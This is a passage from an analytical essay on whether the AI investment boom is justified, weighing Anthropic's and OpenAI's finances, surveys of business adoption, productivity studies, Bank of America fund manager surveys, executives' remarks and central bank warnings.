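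OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, but its total adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.25 of extra costs. Some of the extra spending presumably went to research on future models, which OpenAI could cut if it had to.

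OpenAI's figures also deserve less trust than Anthropic's. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its yearly sales pace at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Anthropic's quarterly figures are unaudited too, but investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus.

### A loss that grows with success

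Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Only $1.26 billion of that loss came from its operations. Another $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to the research firm Sacra's profile of the company, *Anthropic*. The rest came from other items outside its operations.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion through notes that convert into 1% of its shares. When the company is worth $1 trillion, that 1% is worth $10 billion. If the company's value doubles, the 1% is worth $20 billion, so the company records a debt of $20 billion and a loss of $10 billion, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. If its value then falls back to $1 trillion, it records a $10 billion profit.

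The charge therefore grows when investors value Anthropic more highly, and it is not evidence of trouble with customers. It reflects a real cost to earlier shareholders, who promised the lenders part of the company at what turned out to be a low price. But the charge uses no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months.

Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was a little over $8 billion, according to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. That is a lot for a company with revenue of $4.6 billion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, instead cites a $42 billion loss, about five times as large, as a sign that Anthropic's expenses vastly exceed its revenue.

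### Who the customers are

In 2025 two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%. Their share fell to 21% by the third quarter. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year and together accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

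Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. In earlier booms, repeat use by paying customers was the best sign of whether a technology would last or disappoint, and it is very strong among Anthropic's customers.

Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Optimists see room for that share to grow, but Anthropic's products are still a tiny part of what these companies buy.

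Fried also reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic therefore relies on three of its competitors for much of its sales.

### How much of the revenue depends on the boom?

Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups spending investors' money, as the telecoms carriers of the 1990s did. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its revenue comes from them. Some investors guess that its two largest customers in 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Cursor was a start-up that had raised large sums from investors, while Copilot belongs to Microsoft, which could pay from its profits.

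A rough range is still possible. These estimates use the third-quarter figure of 21% for the five largest customers, but the other inputs are guesses:

| Estimate | Boom-funded part of sales to the top five | Boom-funded part of other sales | Boom-funded part of all revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| High | 100% | 15% | 33% |

The middle estimate is about $3 billion a quarter. It may be too high, because boom-funded companies also get money from their own customers. If half of what they pay Anthropic comes from those customers, the middle estimate falls to 9%. On the other hand, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Some experts think many of them were copying Anthropic's models by asking enormous numbers of questions and training rival models on the answers. Boom funding may be the source of much of that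 revenue too.

Even on the high estimate, two-thirds of the revenue comes from elsewhere. Some of that could also be lost in a crash, since ordinary companies cut their budgets in a recession. Even a rough estimate is harder to make for OpenAI. Businesses now provide more than half of its revenue, and much of the rest comes from ChatGPT subscribers, few of whom depend on AI investors for their income.

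Adding up the revenue of every AI company would overstate demand. When a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays a cloud company $58 for computing, the two companies together report $158 of revenue, but the law firm spent only $100.

### How many people and businesses use AI

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to Sacra. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Their use shows that the product is worth their time, but not how much they would pay for it.

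Official surveys of businesses find lower but rapidly rising use. The US Census Bureau found that about 4% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% two years later. In late 2025, it began asking about use in any part of the business, and the figure was about 18%. The EU's statistics office, Eurostat, counts only businesses with at least ten employees, and its figure rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. These numbers are about a year old, so current use is probably higher.

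The Census figure counts a small shop the same as a large bank. Surveys that focus on larger companies find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by economists including Nicholas Bloom, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% said their companies used AI, but roughly nine in ten said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. A company counts as a user even if only a few employees occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email, so adoption figures are weak evidence of benefit.

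### Do people get more done?

Experiments on single tasks often find sizeable gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most, and the best workers gained almost nothing.

Evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers has changed quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment later that year, and programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, a difference that chance could explain. By then the experiment had become hard to run because many programmers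 held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small.

AI can also do some freelance jobs alone. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents the instructions for 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People then judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

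An AI agent that fails on most projects can still be worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and it costs $80 to have the agent try it first and a person check the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. With a 2.5% success rate, this costs $665 on average, more than going straight to the freelancer. With a 41.3% success rate, it costs about $432. At these made-up prices, the agent becomes worth trying when its success rate passes about 13%, so a steady improvement in AI can produce a sudden jump in its use. The saving disappears, though, if checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it.

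### From faster tasks to more output

Sceptics can point out that people may do tasks faster without producing more of what customers want. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

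A gap like this appears when AI speeds up only part of a job. If coding takes a fraction $f$ of the work behind each release and AI makes coding $s$ times as fast, the number of releases is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

A 180% increase means $s$ is 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. The gain could be much larger if AI also took over those tasks.

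The flat downloads are harder to dismiss. People have limited time to try new software, so extra releases may mostly compete for the same users. But companies also write a lot of software for their own use, which download figures don't count.

Companies' own claims of success need similar care. Amazon's chief executive said customers who use its AI shopping assistant are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). But people who ask detailed questions about a product may already be closer to buying it. S&P Global concluded in March 2026 that analysts could not yet connect AI investment to appreciable returns.

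### Has AI raised national productivity?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and attributed this partly to AI.

AI could plausibly explain some of the increase. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated from a survey in late 2024 that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours, and calculated that this could raise productivity across the whole economy by 1.1%. Spread over the two years that ChatGPT had been available, that gain is roughly 0.55 percentage points a year, less than half of the 1.3-point increase in growth. AI has improved since, so its contribution in 2025 may have been larger.

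But workers don't necessarily turn saved time into output. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. AI users saved about 3% of their time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed noticeably. A single year of strong productivity growth is also weak evidence of gains from AI. American productivity rose sharply in 2020 and fell in 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

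Optimists reply that large gains come late. Wang and Chen cite the economic historian Paul David, who argued in 1990 that electricity had taken decades to raise productivity because factories first had to reorganise around it. Companies may have to change in similar ways to get much from AI. The argument is reasonable, but people could make it about any technology that hasn't raised productivity yet, including one that never will. It becomes more convincing if the companies that reorganise most around AI pull ahead of their competitors.

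### Are investors subsidising customers?

Anthropic's sales mostly do not depend on investors paying part of customers' bills, as an AI company's sales might if it sold below cost. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing, including research and training as well as serving customers. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that about 44% of second-quarter revenue was left after the cost of serving customers.

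Those are averages, so Anthropic could still lose money on subscribers who pay a fixed monthly price and use its models heavily. But subscriptions provided 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the other 79% came from customers who pay for what they use. OpenAI may be subsidising its customers more, since it spends over twice its revenue.

A less visible subsidy could come from the cloud companies. If they have built too much and rent out computing at prices too low to earn the return their investors require, their shareholders will be covering part of the cost of everyone's AI use. But so far computing seems scarce rather than cheap, since Anthropic paid extra to get it at short notice.

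Higher prices would drive away some customers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes businesses' high AI bills as a possible weakness for Anthropic. But large customers whose AI bills are 0.1% of their expenses could afford to pay twice as much if the benefits justified it.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

Because anyone can download an open model, many companies can compete to offer it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a very large open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. American computing companies run it on U.S. servers, which helps with customers who don't want to send data to China. Cursor, possibly one of Anthropic's largest customers, built its own coding model on an earlier version of Kimi.

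Competition hasn't yet done much damage to Anthropic's revenue, although sceptics conclude that today's leading developers can't keep charging high prices. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Many customers also still pay extra for the newest models. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of the company's revenue.

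That last figure is good news for investors because customers value improvements enough to pay for them, but bad news because Anthropic has to keep making expensive new models just to keep its sales. Customers can also leave quickly. Sacra cites a report that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Michael Levine, finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space."

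None of this is a reason to doubt that AI matters, because developers' revenue can fall while people use AI more. If the price of using AI falls by 60% and customers use twice as much, revenue falls by 20%.

### What investment can still reveal

Thousands of companies now pay for AI and keep buying more, and AI agents can do many freelance projects they couldn't do a year earlier. For someone who already knows this, the size of the boom adds much less evidence that AI will matter.

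Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, also disclosed in its prospectus how much it sells and how much computing it has promised to buy. Previously, only insiders knew such figures for AI developers, and cloud companies' building plans gave outsiders a clue to them.

Investment still tells us something about AI's future, partly because developers see models before they release them. This is useful because there is still little direct evidence that AI has a large effect on the economy. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. The benefits to customers may be many times larger, but productivity figures don't yet clearly show such gains.

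We can conclude much less about profits from the same evidence. Fried cites a venture capital firm's calculation that Anthropic would need 50% growth to be worth $2 trillion. Its sales could grow that fast even if customers switch to cheaper models for routine work, as long as they also find enough difficult work that only the best models can do. Nobody can tell from this year's accounts how much of that work there will be, or which developer will have the best model when customers need it.

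## What investors and forecasters say they believe

If investment shows that investors believe in AI, they should also say so in surveys. Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. In November 2026, most thought a large AI company would soon cut its spending, but few had abandoned shares.

### What fund managers said in November 2026

The survey ran from 6 to 12 November, after AI shares had begun falling but before their worst day. John (2026) reports in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* that the survey covered 169 managers with $461 billion to invest.

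A fund is **overweight** in technology if technology makes up a larger share of its holdings than of the index its clients compare it with. **Net overweight** is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. For example, if 50% of managers were overweight and 13% were underweight, net overweight would be 37%. The actual figure fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the largest one-month drop since June 2006.

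Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) points out that the drop doesn't mean technology fell from 37% to 12% of managers' portfolios. If technology makes up 30% of the index, a manager with 27% of clients' money in technology counts as underweight.

The table compares the answers with earlier ones. The October figures come from Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) and John, and the 2025 figures come from Lichtenberg's *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears* (2025) and Baxter's *Fund managers stay hugely bullish* (2025). A dash means these reports give no figure.

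| Answer | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overweight in technology (net) | — | 37% | 12% |
| Overweight in shares generally (net) | 34% | 44% | 41% |
| Companies are overinvesting (net) | 20% | — | 38% |
| A hyperscaler will cut capital spending within six months | — | 30% | 52% |
| An AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | 45% | 23% | 34% |
| Cash, as a share of the fund | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

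A net 38% of managers thought companies were overinvesting, according to Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. Some reports omit that this is a net figure, meaning the share who thought companies were investing too much minus the share who thought they were investing too little. If 8% thought companies were investing too little, for example, then 46% thought they were investing too much. The net figure was a record, and before November 2025 it had not been positive since August 2005.

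Fewer fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage) than a year earlier, but this doesn't show that they were less worried about AI. In November 2026, another 31% chose a credit event at an AI hyperscaler, such as a missed debt payment, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). In total, about 65% named one of these two AI risks.

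Only 16% of the managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, while 42% wanted them to strengthen their finances and 33% wanted them to pay more to shareholders. Yet the four largest cloud companies had just raised their spending plans. Their spending therefore shows what executives believe, but many of their shareholders would prefer that the money be used differently.

Even so, the managers weren't preparing for a disaster. They held very little cash, and only 3% predicted a recession. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that they still ranked buying chip shares as the most crowded trade, meaning the one too many investors had already made.

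### Separate answers about prices and importance

Most of these questions are about prices, spending or debt. The November 2025 survey also covered AI's effects, and 53% of managers said AI was already increasing productivity. In the same survey, 53% said AI shares were in a bubble. The two groups add up to 106%, so at least 6% of managers must have said both, and the overlap could have been much larger.

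The survey that produced headlines about a bubble also found that fund managers chose widespread productivity gains from AI as the development most likely to lift markets in 2026. But fund managers don't measure productivity, and the company surveys that covered it found little effect from AI at the time.

### Stated beliefs follow prices

Surveys of investors are less useful because investors' opinions mostly follow recent prices, as Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) found in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*. They compared six surveys from 1963 to 2011, which covered small investors, households, finance chiefs of large companies and writers of investment newsletters. The surveys largely agreed. Investors expected high returns when shares had recently risen and were expensive, and low returns when shares had recently fallen.

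Investors should probably have expected the reverse, because a buyer who pays more for the same future dividends earns a lower return. Greenwood and Shleifer compared the surveys with several estimates of future returns based on this kind of reasoning, and found that the estimates were usually low when investors expected high returns.

The estimates predicted returns better than the surveys did. Returns tended to be lower after surveyed investors expected higher ones. In Gallup's survey of American investors, optimism peaked in January 2000, when Greenwood and Shleifer calculate that investors expected to earn about 14% over the next year. The S&P 500 fell about 2% in that year. Expectations were lowest in February 2009, at about 4%, and the index rose about 50% over the following year.

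Investors who forecast high returns seem to have meant what they said and acted on it. Greenwood and Shleifer reject the idea that these investors just meant companies would do well, because the surveys asked directly about the stock market, and finance chiefs, who surely understood the question, gave similar answers. Investors also put more money into share funds when they said they were optimistic. Adam, Matveev and Nagel cite three other studies in which investors' expectations rose after good returns.

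If rising prices make investors optimistic, their optimism is poor additional evidence that a boom is justified, because counting both means counting the price rise twice. The same applies to pessimism after a fall. An index of chip shares fell 27% between early October and 16 November 2026, according to Eastmoney, so fund managers would probably have become gloomier about technology whatever AI's prospects were.

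Bank of America treats its survey partly as a contrarian indicator. It regards cash holdings of 4% or less as a signal to sell shares, because managers with little cash have little left to buy with. Lichtenberg reports that the signal had appeared 20 times since 2002 and that shares fell over the following one to three months every time. The signal is much less useful over longer periods. Managers' cash was below 4% in November 2025, but the S&P 500 reached a new record eleven months later.

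Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys asked about the whole stock market, mostly over the next year, so their result doesn't apply equally to every answer about AI. The prediction that a hyperscaler will cut its spending is more specific, and anyone can check it by mid-May 2027. The increase from 30% to 52% is too large to be the result of chance differences in who answered. But even if the managers are right, expensive loans or opposition to data centres could cause a cut as easily as weak demand for AI.

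### Why people buy into what they call a bubble

In October 2026, 45% of fund managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, yet their net overweight in technology was the highest since August 2020, according to JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026). Several explanations could reconcile these findings.

Some managers may hope to sell before prices fall, or fear for their jobs if they miss gains that their rivals make. Others who predict in October that there will be a bubble next year may expect prices to rise before they fall. Even a manager who fears a crash can expect to make money on average. For example, if AI shares have a 45% chance of losing 30% and a 55% chance of gaining 30%, the average result is a 3% gain.

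Executives have said similar things about their own industry. In August 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, and also that investors as a whole were overexcited about it. His remark about investors was about prices, not AI's importance.

Altman's statement that investors are overexcited is more informative than his statement that AI is important, because of his interests. The head of an AI company would call AI important whether or not it was, so his saying so should hardly change anyone's mind. It is more surprising that he called investors overexcited, since he needs their money and OpenAI was then discussing a share sale that would value it at about $500 billion. But his examples of excess were tiny start-ups, which compete with OpenAI for money and staff.

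Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, called AI an "industrial bubble" at a conference in Turin in October 2025. He argued that investors in such a bubble fund bad ideas along with good ones, but society keeps the inventions, as it kept the drugs from the 1990s biotechnology boom. The history of British railways supports this argument, which is a reason for society to welcome the spending but not for investors to expect their money back. The argument also suits Bezos, who owns more of Amazon than any other individual, because Amazon was spending heavily on AI. The following month, the New York Times reported that he was becoming joint head of an AI start-up with $6.2 billion in funding.

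Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so fear of being fired can't explain his willingness to overspend. He seems to see the spending as insurance against a rival with better AI.

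Executives who deny there is a bubble have interests too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in November 2025 that the company saw something very different from a bubble. Nvidia has unusually good information about chip orders, but it gets paid when customers buy chips, whether or not those customers ever earn their money back.

### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which doesn't sell chips or shares, was worried about AI share prices but thought AI could have a substantial effect on the economy. It forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, helped by investment in technology. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter lending, would reduce that growth by 0.4 percentage points. If AI instead raised productivity faster than expected, growth could be up to 0.3 points higher in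 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year higher in the medium term.

The same month, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, noted that AI companies' share prices implied extraordinary growth, yet private lenders were charging these companies about the same interest as other borrowers. It suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits. A month earlier, the Bank of England had warned that American shares were close to their most expensive since the internet boom, and that shares in AI companies were especially expensive.

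These institutions have a reason to lean toward warning, because people blame a central bank much more for missing a crash than for warning of one that never comes. Their warnings can also be right but far too early to act on. In a December 1996 speech, Alan Greenspan, who led the US Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could tell when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500 more than doubled by March 2000, and even at its low point in 2002 it was above its level on the day of the speech.

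### What forecasters expect AI to do for growth

Fund managers and central banks mostly answer questions about prices, not about how much AI will matter. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked people how AI would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public.

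The typical respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% in the medium run. Even employees of AI companies, who have the most to gain from optimism, gave the same typical growth forecast as academic economists. But the groups had read much of the same news and research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

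An extra half percentage point a year adds up to about 2.5% by 2030, roughly half what would justify companies' AI spending in Wachter and Wachter's more moderate scenario. On these numbers, AI would matter, but companies would still be spending too much. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2.0% baseline already includes whatever effect other forecasters expected from AI.

The panel also considered a scenario in which AI progresses extremely quickly and surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the panel's forecasts for 2050 under this scenario: the economy would grow by 3.5% a year, about 10 million fewer people would have jobs, and the richest 10% would own 80% of all wealth. That growth rate is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues call transformative, but the changes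 in work and wealth would still make AI important.

These forecasts may already be out of date. When the survey began, AI agents failed almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and about a year later the best agent completed roughly two in five. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%. Economists would probably put it higher today, but their growth forecasts might not rise much. The panel forecast modest growth largely because it doubted that even very capable AI would greatly speed up the economy.
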